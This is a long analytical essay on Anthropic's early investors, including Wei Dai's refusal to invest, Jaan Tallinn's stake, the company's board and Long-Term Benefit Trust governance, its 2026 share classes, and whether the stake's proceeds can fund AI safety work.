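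Some published estimates of the loss are much too high. In April 2026 Coin360 put the projected value of the original stake at $82.3 billion, or 165 times what Alameda paid. That is about $1,850 for each of the 44.5 million pre-split shares, more than three times the price in the last private round. The most likely mistake is multiplying an old percentage by a new valuation. If a 7.8 percent stake were worth $82.3 billion, the company would be worth about $1.06 trillion, but further dilution after 2024 would have reduced Alameda's stake below 7.8 percent.

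In these remarks, as the press has reported them, Bankman-Fried treats Anthropic as a profitable asset that lawyers sold too soon, and does not mention AI safety. This is only weak evidence that he mainly wanted a return, because he has been trying to show that FTX was solvent, and only the share price matters for that.

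## Wei Dai's decision not to invest

Anthropic invited Wei Dai to invest in its first round, but he declined because he thought he would be contributing to existential risk. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who also feared advanced AI, did invest. Dai says he doesn't regret his decision, even though the shares would have made him a great deal of money.

*Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with Dai, describes him as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency and for his long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory.

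### The invitation

Dai described the offer in the summer of 2025, in the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wrote that the round valued Anthropic at $1 billion, well above both reported valuations for the Series A. He may have rounded the figure from memory, or Anthropic may have first sought a higher valuation than it got. He did not say how much he could have invested. Tallinn later discussed the refusal without disputing it.

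According to Dai, Anthropic invited a number of effective altruists and rationalists to invest. They belonged to an overlapping community that formed partly around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and the company seemed to him to want their implicit endorsement.

Dai also considered a more favorable explanation, that Anthropic wanted people who feared AI to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, he would have invested through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools investors' money and holds the shares in its own name. Its manager, who was not known for worrying much about existential risk, would have held any voting rights. Anthropic told him that startups often do this. Dai accepted that but pointed out that some vehicles let their investors direct the votes.

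The arrangement is only weak evidence that Anthropic wanted endorsements, since it also saves a startup from dealing with dozens of small shareholders. But it meant Dai would have had little of the influence Tallinn hoped to gain.

### Why he declined

Dai did not want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that he expected Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. Investing can signal this because investors usually examine a company before risking their money on it. When an investor is known for fearing AI, other people may assume that the investor judged the company safe as well as financially sound, an assurance that a venture firm investing the same amount could not have given.

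Dai had formed his view of Dario Amodei's thinking from "The Big Blob of Compute," a private document that Amodei wrote and later discussed in interviews. Dai recalls that it was one of the main reasons he wrote a 2019 post about how much discussion was happening in private documents, so he had read it about two years before Anthropic existed. In the 2025 discussion, he did not say which of Amodei's ideas had worried him.

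The general public would probably have hardly noticed an investment by Dai, since someone who joined through a pooled vehicle would probably have been one of the unnamed "others" in Anthropic's announcement. Word could still have spread among the people Anthropic hoped to hire, many of whom would have known his name. His refusal was even less visible, because he kept quiet about it until 2023. He thought it would be bad etiquette to discuss views he knew from a private document. He therefore withheld an endorsement without warning anyone who was thinking of joining the company.

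He also wanted to avoid getting personally involved in something he believed increased existential risk. Unlike Tallinn's displacement argument, this reason doesn't depend on whether the investment would have made a difference. Most people think it can be right to refuse to take part in something harmful even if someone else will do it. In a separate discussion, Dai listed AI laboratories "trying to save the world by racing with each other" as a case in which poor philosophical reasoning had left the world worse off.

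Another important reason not to invest was that owning shares might bias Dai in Anthropic's favor, both in what he said and in what he thought. Disclosing the shares would have helped readers allow for his interest, but it would have done much less to protect his own thinking, since people are bad at noticing when their judgment has shifted. Dai's main contribution to the field is his writing, so even a small bias could have done him more harm than it would do an ordinary investor.

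A participant in the 2025 discussion asked Wei Dai for older evidence that he had declined because of the risk rather than because he expected a poor return. The earliest evidence he could offer was a comment from 2023. By then the Series B had priced the shares at more than four times what the first investors paid, so he already had a missed gain to explain. No public evidence from 2021 confirms his motive, but his account fits the doubts he says he had in 2019, and there is no particular reason to disbelieve it.

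### Investing while criticizing

Another participant thought Dai could have invested while saying publicly that he wasn't endorsing the company. His money would have been trivial next to Anthropic's other funding, so the founders would have become just as rich without it. The same person warned against a "purity spiral," in which people hold each other to ever stricter standards.

A critic of Anthropic disagreed. He argued that early investors make much more difference than later ones, and that most of the early staff had joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse the company, so those endorsements account for a large part of Anthropic's value. He also thought that an investor who criticized the company would at least lose the chance to join later rounds, and would face financial losses and social pressure for speaking out. He conceded that at least one investor in Anthropic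 had plausibly made the right choice.

The claim about recruitment matters most because, if it is true, even small investors helped the company grow. But he named no employees who had joined for that reason, and Tallinn is unsure of the effect. The threat of exclusion is plausible, though it matters less to someone who wants to buy shares once and keep them.

### "I don't regret it"

Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted his decision, since he could have done a lot of good with 350 times the money. The questioner probably took that multiple from the growth in Anthropic's total valuation. Because of dilution, a Series A share had risen less, about 230-fold by the last private round. The questioner also asked whether any return would have persuaded Dai to invest, assuming that his investment did not cause the company's growth.

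Dai answered that he didn't regret it, and he did not name a return that would have changed his mind. He had no regrets partly because he has trouble finding people or projects he can be confident won't do more harm than good. He said that well-meaning people often make things worse and gave Anthropic as an example.

Even among people who share his fears, he also finds few whose views are close enough to his that he trusts their strategy. When Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was trying to build a safe AI itself, he thought it should be campaigning for a pause. Now that it campaigns for one, he worries that it concentrates too much on misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and is too sure that this will happen. He fears that if misalignment turned out to be fairly easy to prevent, a backlash would make other dangers from AI harder to deal with.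 He said he had often regretted his past attempts to direct resources to others, and that the overall effect of those attempts may even have been negative.

This explains why a return of 350 times didn't move him. It would have turned $100,000 into $35 million, but a higher return only multiplies the effect of his donations. If Dai expects his donations to do about as much harm as good, $35 million is no more useful to him than $100,000, and if he expects them to do net harm, it is worse.

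Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and giving away the proceeds requires more confidence in the recipients. He has similar doubts about whether particular grants help, but he keeps making them. Dai thinks the donations would have to be "clearly net positive" to justify the investment in Anthropic.

His answer is less convincing for donations outside the field of AI, such as to poor families or hospitals, where he would have had less reason to fear a backlash. He would still have had to weigh the good those donations did against any increase in the risk of extinction, and someone who takes that risk as seriously as he does might decline to invest anyway.

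Dai acknowledged that refusing to invest had a downside. He related his decision to "strategy stealing," the idea that a well-meaning party can keep up with a ruthless one by copying whatever it does to gain power, and asked how he was supposed to copy a strategy he considered unethical. If the people with the strongest scruples stay out of AI companies, the wealth and influence go to people with weaker ones.

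Dai objected for the same reason to Bostrom's paper, which proposed leaving advanced AI to companies that sell shares widely and remain under government regulation. He thought this would legitimize enormous gains for founders and early investors who, in his judgment, had made the world less safe. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, presents this as an incentive problem, because the rewards could encourage others to do the same.

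Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who had invested under the existing rules. He thought moral praise and blame might be a better response to their actions. He said governments could also tax the largest gains more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. That would reduce early investors' rewards, but they could still become extremely rich.

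### One investor or many

In his exchange with Ellen, Tallinn accepted that people could fairly criticize his policy of investing in AI "from the FDT perspective," meaning functional decision theory, and he cited Dai's refusal to invest.

Decision theory studies how a rational person should choose. In causal decision theory, you pick the act that will cause the best results, treating other people's choices as fixed unless your act influences them. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, you choose as if you were deciding the result of your way of reasoning wherever anyone uses it. If someone else reasons exactly as you do, you should expect them to make the same decision.

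The difference is clearest when two identical computer programs must each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Each program scores slightly higher by betraying, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both betray. Under causal reasoning each program should betray, while under functional decision theory each should cooperate, because identical programs given the same problem will make the same choice.

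Investors can face a similar problem. Suppose a startup wants $100 million and asks ten people who fear AI for $10 million each. If some of the ten decline, venture firms will replace up to $40 million.

| Investors who decline | Money from the remaining investors | Money from venture firms | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 4 | $60 million | $40 million | $100 million |
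| 5 | $50 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| 10 | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |

An investor who expects the other nine to invest is right that declining alone won't reduce the total. But if all ten reason this way, the startup gets its full $100 million, when it would have gotten $40 million if all ten had declined.

If venture firms would have supplied the full $100 million, even ten refusals would not have reduced the total. By Tallinn's own estimate of how easily Anthropic could have replaced his money, the policy argument is weak when applied to funding. It is stronger when applied to endorsement, which venture firms couldn't have replaced. If everyone known for fearing AI had declined, Anthropic would have had no such investor to mention to recruits.

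Dai did not accept this defense of his decision. He replied that he doesn't endorse using functional decision theory here because, at the current stage of research, he is very confused about how to apply such theories in practice. He had himself proposed an earlier theory of the same kind, updateless decision theory, but for practical decisions he mostly relies on a mix of other views, including ordinary causal game theory and common-sense ethics.

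Dai's best guess is that there is very little "logical correlation" between people, meaning that you can infer little from one person's reasoning about what another will decide. People differ in their tolerance for risk, their attitudes to spending and donating, their ethical beliefs and how far they trust others' intentions. He suspects that the group whose decisions correlate with his own is tiny, perhaps just copies of himself in other possible universes. If he is right, an investor in the example should look only at the first row of the table.

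Tallinn apologized for misdescribing Dai's reasons. He said he uses the term "FDT" casually, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like himself, and that he thought he and Dai could plausibly belong to the same group.

Their decisions in 2021 suggest that Dai is closer to the truth. Both men feared AI and could have invested in the same company, but Dai stayed out while the other man led the round. Another participant in the exchange thought that functional decision theory could only link the decisions of people who believe in it. If you decline purely because the theory tells you to, those who reject it will go on investing.

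But the policy argument doesn't require functional decision theory, because investors can also agree to decline together, as Ellen thought they should have done, or one of them can decline publicly and persuade others. Dai declined privately, so his refusal could not have persuaded anyone, but if Tallinn had refused to lead the Series A and explained why, some of the other investors might have reconsidered.

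### Tallinn's call with Soares and Yudkowsky

Tallinn shared Dai's worry about seeming to endorse Anthropic, and his call with Soares and Yudkowsky was about that worry. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky appears to have published an account of the call. They had written the paper on functional decision theory, so they were well placed to raise the policy argument, but there is no public evidence that they did.

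Tallinn's decision to go ahead doesn't mean they approved. They may have advised against it, or they may have thought a worried investor was better than an indifferent one. He had more reason than Dai to care about appearances, because he was leading the round. He could have published his doubts when Anthropic announced the round, but they did not appear until almost two years later.

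## What control the early investors received

As far as public sources show, the early investors gained little formal control over Anthropic. Series A investors received voting shares, Moskovitz at some point became a board observer, and Tallinn argued for a director he trusted. Anthropic itself designed the two arrangements meant to hold it to its mission: its legal status as a public benefit corporation and a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

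The agreements that Tallinn and the others signed in 2021 are still not public. Venture investors commonly negotiate rights to see financial information, buy into later rounds and veto certain changes to the company's charter. Anthropic's first backers may have had all, some or none of these rights.

### Luke Muehlhauser's board seat

Tallinn turned down a board seat but wanted a director who would be "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about," he told Semafor. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser had ties to two of the first investors, since Tallinn had long been close to MIRI and Moskovitz was Open Philanthropy's main funder.

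Muehlhauser did join the board, but it is unclear when he joined or who elected him. The terms of a priced round often let the lead investor name a director. If Tallinn had that right, he probably wouldn't have needed to argue for his candidate, so his wording suggests that the founders made the decision and he tried to influence it. The founders could have elected Muehlhauser without Tallinn's votes, because they and their staff held about four-fifths of the shares after the Series A.

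A director also owes his duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, so he can't simply take instructions from whoever recommended him. Muehlhauser could ask questions, see plans early and vote. By 2024 the other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, a venture firm. A version of Anthropic's charter that critics later examined gives the chief executive a second vote when the board is tied. If that rule already applied, Dario Amodei's second vote would have let him and Daniela Amodei carry any ordinary decision, even if Muehlhauser and Razavi both voted against it.

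Muehlhauser left the board in May 2024. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* announced that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had chosen Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, and that Muehlhauser had "separately" decided to step down to concentrate on Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said the seat conflicted with his work there, particularly with its policy advocacy.

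Muehlhauser's reason is plausible. A director learns secrets about a company that regulation would affect, and his opponents in a policy debate could have accused him of working for the company. Some observers were not persuaded, arguing that something is wrong at Anthropic if sitting on its board is incompatible with campaigning for strong regulation, and that Open Philanthropy mostly funded policy work the company supported anyway.

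Tallinn had no known right to name a successor. Kreps came from business software, and the people the Trust chose later have also had careers outside AI safety.

It is unclear whether Tallinn was ever a board observer, since Semafor reports only that he declined a seat. Observers hear much of the same confidential information as directors, so the role would have raised some of the same conflict of interest that led him to decline the seat. Boards can usually ask observers to leave during sensitive discussions, so Moskovitz's access as an observer depends partly on what the directors allow.

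### What a public benefit corporation lets a stockholder enforce

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls this corporate structure the company's first step in designing its governance.

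The form mostly protects directors. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders can sue directors who openly put some other cause ahead of them. At Anthropic, the board can hold back a profitable model because it seems dangerous and answer that it was balancing the interests it is required to balance. In its prospectus, the company warned buyers that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

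Delaware's statute gives much less help to a stockholder who thinks the company is being reckless. It protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A court would not ask whether the launch of Claude 3 was wise. If the directors had discussed the danger and decided that the benefits were greater, a stockholder who sued would very probably lose.

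Members of the public can't sue over the balancing. Stockholders of a private company can, but only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2 percent of the shares. Just after the Series A, a stake that size cost about $12.5 million. Tallinn may well have owned that much, but smaller holders would have had to combine their shares. The Series B share issue then diluted a 2 percent stake to about 1.4 percent.

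At a listed company, plaintiffs must own 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 offer price of November 2026, $2 million worth was about 24,100 shares, a tiny fraction of 1 percent. The listing therefore made it much easier for an early investor to bring such a case, though it didn't improve the chances of winning.

There is no sign that Tallinn or anyone else made the legal form a condition of investing. They knew about it, since the company's name included "PBC".

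### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Stockholders normally elect a company's directors, so Anthropic gave the Trust a special kind of stock. When the Series C closed in May 2023, the company amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Trust may hold, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. These shares carry no claim on the company's value, but they let the trustees elect and remove certain directors.

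That power grew in stages, with time and as Anthropic raised more money. The Trust could fill one seat at first, and Anthropic said it would control a majority of the board within four years. The Trust first appointed Kreps, a year after the Series C. It later appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and in April 2026 Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the right to elect a majority took effect in February 2026, more than a year before the deadline.

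The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so an investor can't buy influence over them. One of the five trustee positions was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

A body that chooses its own members can drift away from the concerns of its first ones. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI risk, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, who had also worked on AI risk. Both had left by the spring of 2024. According to the thezvi blog's reading of the prospectus, the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." That fairly describes its appointments, though a director from another industry can still listen to experts and vote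 to delay a model.

The Trust can't give orders to Anthropic's managers. It can't dismiss Dario Amodei itself, for example, and would have to elect directors willing to do so. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

### Whether the investors asked for it

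Anthropic says that it wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the Series A investment documents in 2021, so the first investors knew that something like the Trust was coming. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to rework the legal structure and look for suitable people.

So Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research agreed to documents that provided for such a committee. This is the best evidence of any governance term that came with their money, but the public record doesn't show whether they proposed the committee or simply welcomed it when they saw the documents. The founders had their own reasons to want independent directors after their dispute with OpenAI's management.

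It is also not known whether the investors approved the final version. Under Delaware law, a change to the charter generally needs the votes of a majority of the shares entitled to vote. The founders and their staff held that majority, so they could approve a change without the investors unless the 2021 agreements gave the Series A investors a veto. Holders of the non-voting Series B stock had no general vote.

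### Could stockholders override the Trust?

Anthropic calls the Trust an experiment and has said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains seats. But the company did not at first publish the required percentages, and in 2024 critics complained that the Trust might be powerless. They argued that if a few big investors could abolish it, the trustees would have to avoid annoying those investors.

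Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel at the time, said that Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would not count toward the supermajority needed to rewrite the Long-Term Benefit Trust's rules, and neither would Series B shares.

This settled the objection about Amazon and Google but did not show who did have the votes. AI Lab Watch later published parts of the charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. One clause, which appears to cover changes to the Trust's powers, provides two ways of making them.

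The first route needs the agreement of three groups. One is the founders, who vote a set proportion of their own common stock, according to the fuller text in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The others are the holders of at least half of the Series A shares and the holders of at least 75 percent of the votes attached to the other voting preferred stock. The second route needs 85 percent of all the votes in the company, excluding non-voting shares and the Trust's shares.

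The requirement for half of the Series A shares is the clearest special power the first investors are known to have had, because later investors and the founders could not use the first route without them. Half of those shares had cost about $62.3 million. Even if Tallinn had put all of his estimated $60 million into that round, he would have held about 48 percent of the shares. He could not have blocked the route alone, but could have done so with the help of almost any other investor in the round.

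A majority might have bypassed the Series A holders by the second route. If the clause already read this way when the Series C closed, the Series A shares carried roughly 16 percent of the possible votes, based on the share counts from Forge and Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024). Blocking this route took 15 percent, so the holders could also have blocked it if nearly all of them voted together. Any sizable issue of new voting shares would have taken them below that threshold.

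The Series A investors could use this power to help protect the Trust from other stockholders, but not to stop a launch, choose a trustee or remove a director.

AI Lab Watch wrote that if Anthropic had been referring to this clause, its public description was "odd and misleading." It acknowledged that the company might have meant the trust agreement, a separate contract. Anthropic has said that the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can also enforce this agreement. One critic suspected that this was another way to disable the Trust. A more innocent explanation is that the Trust exists for a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries, so somebody else needs the right to go to court if the trustees ignore that purpose. The earliest investors would have been the first to meet a minimum holding period, but neither the period nor the required percentage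 of stock was public at the time.

Investors can also have influence without votes. In a message to staff about raising money from Gulf states, Dario Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give investors "some soft power." He thought Anthropic should accept what money it could get without conditions and then resist pressure from the investors. The first investors had very little of this influence left once Anthropic could raise billions from Amazon and Google.

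### The share classes of 2026

Anthropic replaced its voting rules when it listed in November 2026. Preferred stock normally becomes common stock in a listing, so the Series A holders have presumably lost their separate vote. The company now has five classes of common stock, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that only one of them was for sale.

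| Class | Who holds it | General vote | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and most other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company formed by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None, but it elects four of the seven directors | No |
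| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most stockholder proposals. The Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of that vote, so the founders win it even if the company issues more Class A shares. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four can therefore decide, and quotes the company's warning that Class A buyers can't change the result "regardless of how they vote."

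Popular AI reports that if the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The group has seven members, so a tie is possible only if someone abstains or leaves. A tie would be one of the few cases in which an outside stockholder's vote could matter while the founders are in charge.

Neither the founders nor the Trust can elect the whole board, so each partly checks the other. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which would weaken that check. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Outside investors have no equivalent class, even those who bought their shares to make AI safer.

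The Class F share will end once enough of the founders have left. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies use this arrangement to slow takeovers, because a hostile buyer can replace only about a third of the directors in a year. The Trust will keep its four seats unless holders of 85 percent of the Class A shares vote to take them back.

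### The vote of a 1 percent holder

An early investor's share of the votes used to fall more slowly than their share of the company. An investor who owned 1 percent of the company before the Series B owned about 0.68 percent after it, but still had roughly 0.9 percent of the votes because the new shares carried none.

The Class F share ended that advantage. All Class A shares together now have 49.9 percent of the general vote, so a holder's percentage of the vote is 0.499 times their percentage of Class A. Consistent with this formula, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, or 3.2 percent of the class, and 1.6 percent of the total vote.

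| Vote | Weight of a holder with 1% of Class A |
|---|---|
| Electing three directors, while the founders' share exists | 0.499% |
| The same election, if the founders are deadlocked | About 1% |
| The same election, after the founders' share has lapsed | 1% |
| Electing the Trust's four directors | None |
| Taking those four seats back, after the founders' share has lapsed | 1 of the 85 percentage points required |

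The figures are slightly higher for someone who owns 1 percent of the whole company, all in Class A. According to Zinner, Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the outstanding stock, all of it in Class N. Class A is therefore at most 72 percent of the company, so 1 percent of the company is at least 1.39 percent of Class A. That stake carries about 0.69 percent of the general vote, or a little more. The same stake in Class N would carry no general vote. It isn't clear which class the old non-voting Series B stock converted into.

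Even if they voted together, the first investors would now have little voting power. The founders' figures imply about 7.4 billion Class A shares. After the ten-for-one split, the entire Series A is about 486 million shares, which would be 6.6 percent of Class A if all of them converted. Those shares made up a fifth of the company in 2021 and would carry about 3.3 percent of the general vote today.

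They would also fall well short of the 15 percent needed to stop other stockholders from taking back the Trust's seats. The seven founders own about 22 percent of Class A and could block this by themselves as long as they keep most of their shares. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the Class F share is due to lapse only after most of them have left.

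## What the stakes became worth and whether they can fund safety work

At the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing, Tallinn's shares were worth about $15.6 billion, roughly 260 times what Forbes estimates he paid for them. He has defended investing in AI partly by saying that he spends the proceeds on AI safety. His Anthropic stake may not have produced any proceeds so far. He can't sell his shares yet and may have to wait until November 2027. He has admitted that his policy of spending the proceeds on safety works badly if powerful AI arrives soon.

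### The first two weeks of trading

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that the offering consisted of 980 million shares, with an option for the banks running the sale to buy 147 million more. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* puts the total raised at $93.5 billion, so the banks seem to have bought all the extra shares.

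The stock opened the next day at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). It lost about half of that gain within 30 minutes and closed at $97.17. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3 percent that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*).

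CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares first traded below $83 on November 24 and touched $73.85 the next day. They recovered quickly, closing at $110.76 on December 1, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026), and at $121.04 on December 3.

### Tallinn's 188 million shares

CzechCrunch reports a Forbes estimate that Tallinn invested $60 million over the two rounds and holds 1.15 percent of Anthropic. It values the stake at $15.6 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Ámbito values it at $11.1 billion after the private round of May 2026, when shares cost $58.90, adjusted for the later split, and at $21 billion when trading opened. All three valuations imply about 188 million shares, but they probably all come from Forbes, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that number.

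| Date | Share price | Value of 188 million shares | Multiple of $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, last private round | $58.90 | $11.1 billion | 185 |
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $15.6 billion | 260 |
| November 19, opening trade | $111.50 | $21.0 billion | 349 |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $18.3 billion | 304 |
| November 25, lowest trade | $73.85 | $13.9 billion | 231 |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | $22.8 billion | 379 |

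The estimates also imply that Tallinn put about $45 million into the Series A and $15 million into the Series B. Adjusted for the split, a Series A share cost about 26 cents and a Series B share $1.12, so $60 million buys 188 million shares only if about 174 million came from the Series A and 14 million from the Series B. He would then have supplied about 36 percent of the Series A.

That calculation assumes Tallinn has never sold any shares or bought any elsewhere. Forbes may also have had to guess how the shares were divided to estimate his stake. Tallinn has not disclosed his holding, and Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* notes that its value depends partly on whether he has sold shares.

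Published estimates of the stake differ by billions of euros, according to Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026). A likely cause is that people apply the 1.15 percent to different share counts. That percentage dates from the May round, when a valuation of $965 billion implied about 16.4 billion shares on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes stock options and other rights to shares not yet issued.

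After the listing, Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares outstanding, and 1.15 percent of them would be worth $12.6 billion at $83 a share. The same percentage of the fully diluted valuation at that price, about $1.5 trillion, is $17.3 billion. Neither figure is right if he owns 188 million shares. The difference between outstanding and fully diluted shares also explains why the press valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when the stock was at $111.50, but at $1.63 trillion two weeks later, when it was at $122.18.

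Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the estimated stake by $188 million, which is more than the total of about $140 million that Ámbito says Tallinn has donated to work on AI safety, biosecurity and existential risk.

### The case for investing and giving away the proceeds

Besides the claim that Anthropic would have been funded anyway, Tallinn argues that he gives more when he is richer and that his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly.

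An unstated step in his reasoning is that shares in AI companies should be worth most if AI advances quickly. That would make them a hedge, an investment that pays off when other things go badly. A donor who owned only government bonds would have about the same amount to give whether AI stalled or advanced quickly, but Tallinn would have much more if it advanced quickly, which is when he thinks the danger is greater.

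The hedge covers some futures better than others:

| What happens | Value of Anthropic shares | Need for safety work | Can he spend the money in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development stalls | Low | Lower | Yes, but there is less of it |
| AI advances fast over several years | High | High | Yes |
| AI becomes uncontrollable within months | High on paper | Highest | Mostly no |
| A competitor leaves Anthropic far behind | Low | High | There is little to spend |

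In the 2025 online discussion of his policy, someone asked Tallinn whether he had taken any profits out of Anthropic, and how likely he was to do so before AI transformed or destroyed the world. He replied that illiquidity, the difficulty of turning shares into cash, was a big constraint on his philanthropy, and that "in very short timelines" his policy "does not work too well." He didn't say whether he had sold anything.

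This is a substantial concession, since Tallinn thinks such timelines are possible. His policy is supposed to be most useful when AI moves fastest, but it stops being useful if AI moves too fast. Unlike an ordinary investor, who can wait for a better time to sell, he is trying to use the money before a deadline he can't predict.

The size of the gain makes up for a lot of this risk. If he had donated the money in 2021 and 2022, safety groups would have received $60 million. At the offer price, a 10 percent chance of selling in time would be worth $1.56 billion to them on average, or 26 times as much. Judged only by expected dollars, investing beats giving unless the chance of being too late is above 99.6 percent.

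That comparison overstates the case for investing, because it uses a return nobody could have counted on in 2021. It also treats every dollar as equally useful, although the first few researchers a field hires usually matter more than the thousandth. If each tenfold increase in a budget does the same amount of good, a 260-fold increase does only about 2.4 times as much good as a tenfold one. A donor who would have only a 10 percent chance of giving in time after waiting might therefore do better to give the original sum immediately.

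The comparison also leaves out any harm from speeding Anthropic up, which the donations would have to outweigh.

### Waiting for the lock-up to end

After a listing, earlier shareholders usually have to wait before selling, so that they don't all sell at once. Anthropic's restrictions end in stages. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock market site, up to 303 million shares become available on December 15, 2026, and up to about 3 billion after the first-quarter results in 2027, or on May 17 of that year at the latest. Founders and shareholders with more than 0.5 percent of the company may have to wait up to 365 days.

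Tallinn's estimated stake is well above 0.5 percent on any share count. Ámbito reports that the year-long limit applies to "certain" holders of that size, so he may have different terms or be able to sell some shares earlier. CzechCrunch says he can't sell yet. If he has to wait the full year, he will have held his first shares for about six and a half years before he can sell them on the stock market. Grantees would then need time to hire people and start projects, so the money would pay for very little research before 2028.

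He doesn't seem to have sold any shares in the offering either. Existing shareholders sold 23.65 million of the shares in the offering. Each of the seven founders had planned to sell just over 3.3 million, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, and each received about $280 million, according to УНН's *Засновники Anthropic отримали майже $2 млрд під час рекордного IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, that is about 3.4 million shares per founder, or 23.6 million in total, which leaves almost none for Tallinn, Moskovitz or any other early investor to have sold.

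The lock-up doesn't stop Tallinn from giving. When trading opened, his estimated fortune was $22.4 billion, with $21 billion in Anthropic and about $1.4 billion elsewhere. Ámbito reports that his other assets included an indirect holding in SpaceX, which may have been worth more than $400 million after its listing in June. Some of the rest is in startups that are also hard to sell, but he could probably raise his giving well above its past level before selling any Anthropic shares.

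He could also promise grants now and pay them later. A research group that trusted the promise could sign a lease or recruit staff a year earlier, and other donors might cover its costs in the meantime. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, has suggested something similar about Anthropic wealth in general. He argued that if large donations are coming, a dollar given before they arrive is worth more than one given afterwards. But a promise backed by a single volatile stock is risky for the recipient. Between November 25 and December 3, Tallinn's stake rose in value by nearly $9 billion, and it could fall by as much before he can sell.

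Selling would also undo what Tallinn invested to do, which was to take the place of less safety-minded investors. He can't choose who buys his shares on a stock exchange, and most buyers will care mainly about the return. But his votes now count for very little, so selling the shares to fund safety work seems better than keeping them.

A sale might even slow Anthropic slightly. The company warned in its prospectus that heavy selling by existing holders could lower the share price and make it harder to raise capital, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. One person's sales would have a tiny effect when billions of other shares are coming onto the market, but any slowdown would be welcome to someone worried about speed.

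### The stake and his past giving

Tallinn does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants mainly to groups working on existential risk. Its grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn has said about half of his philanthropy isn't in the fund's published list, so his total giving in 2024 may have been closer to $80 million. The table compares these sums with the value of his estimated stake at the offer price.

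| | Amount | Shares he would have to sell at $83 | Part of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
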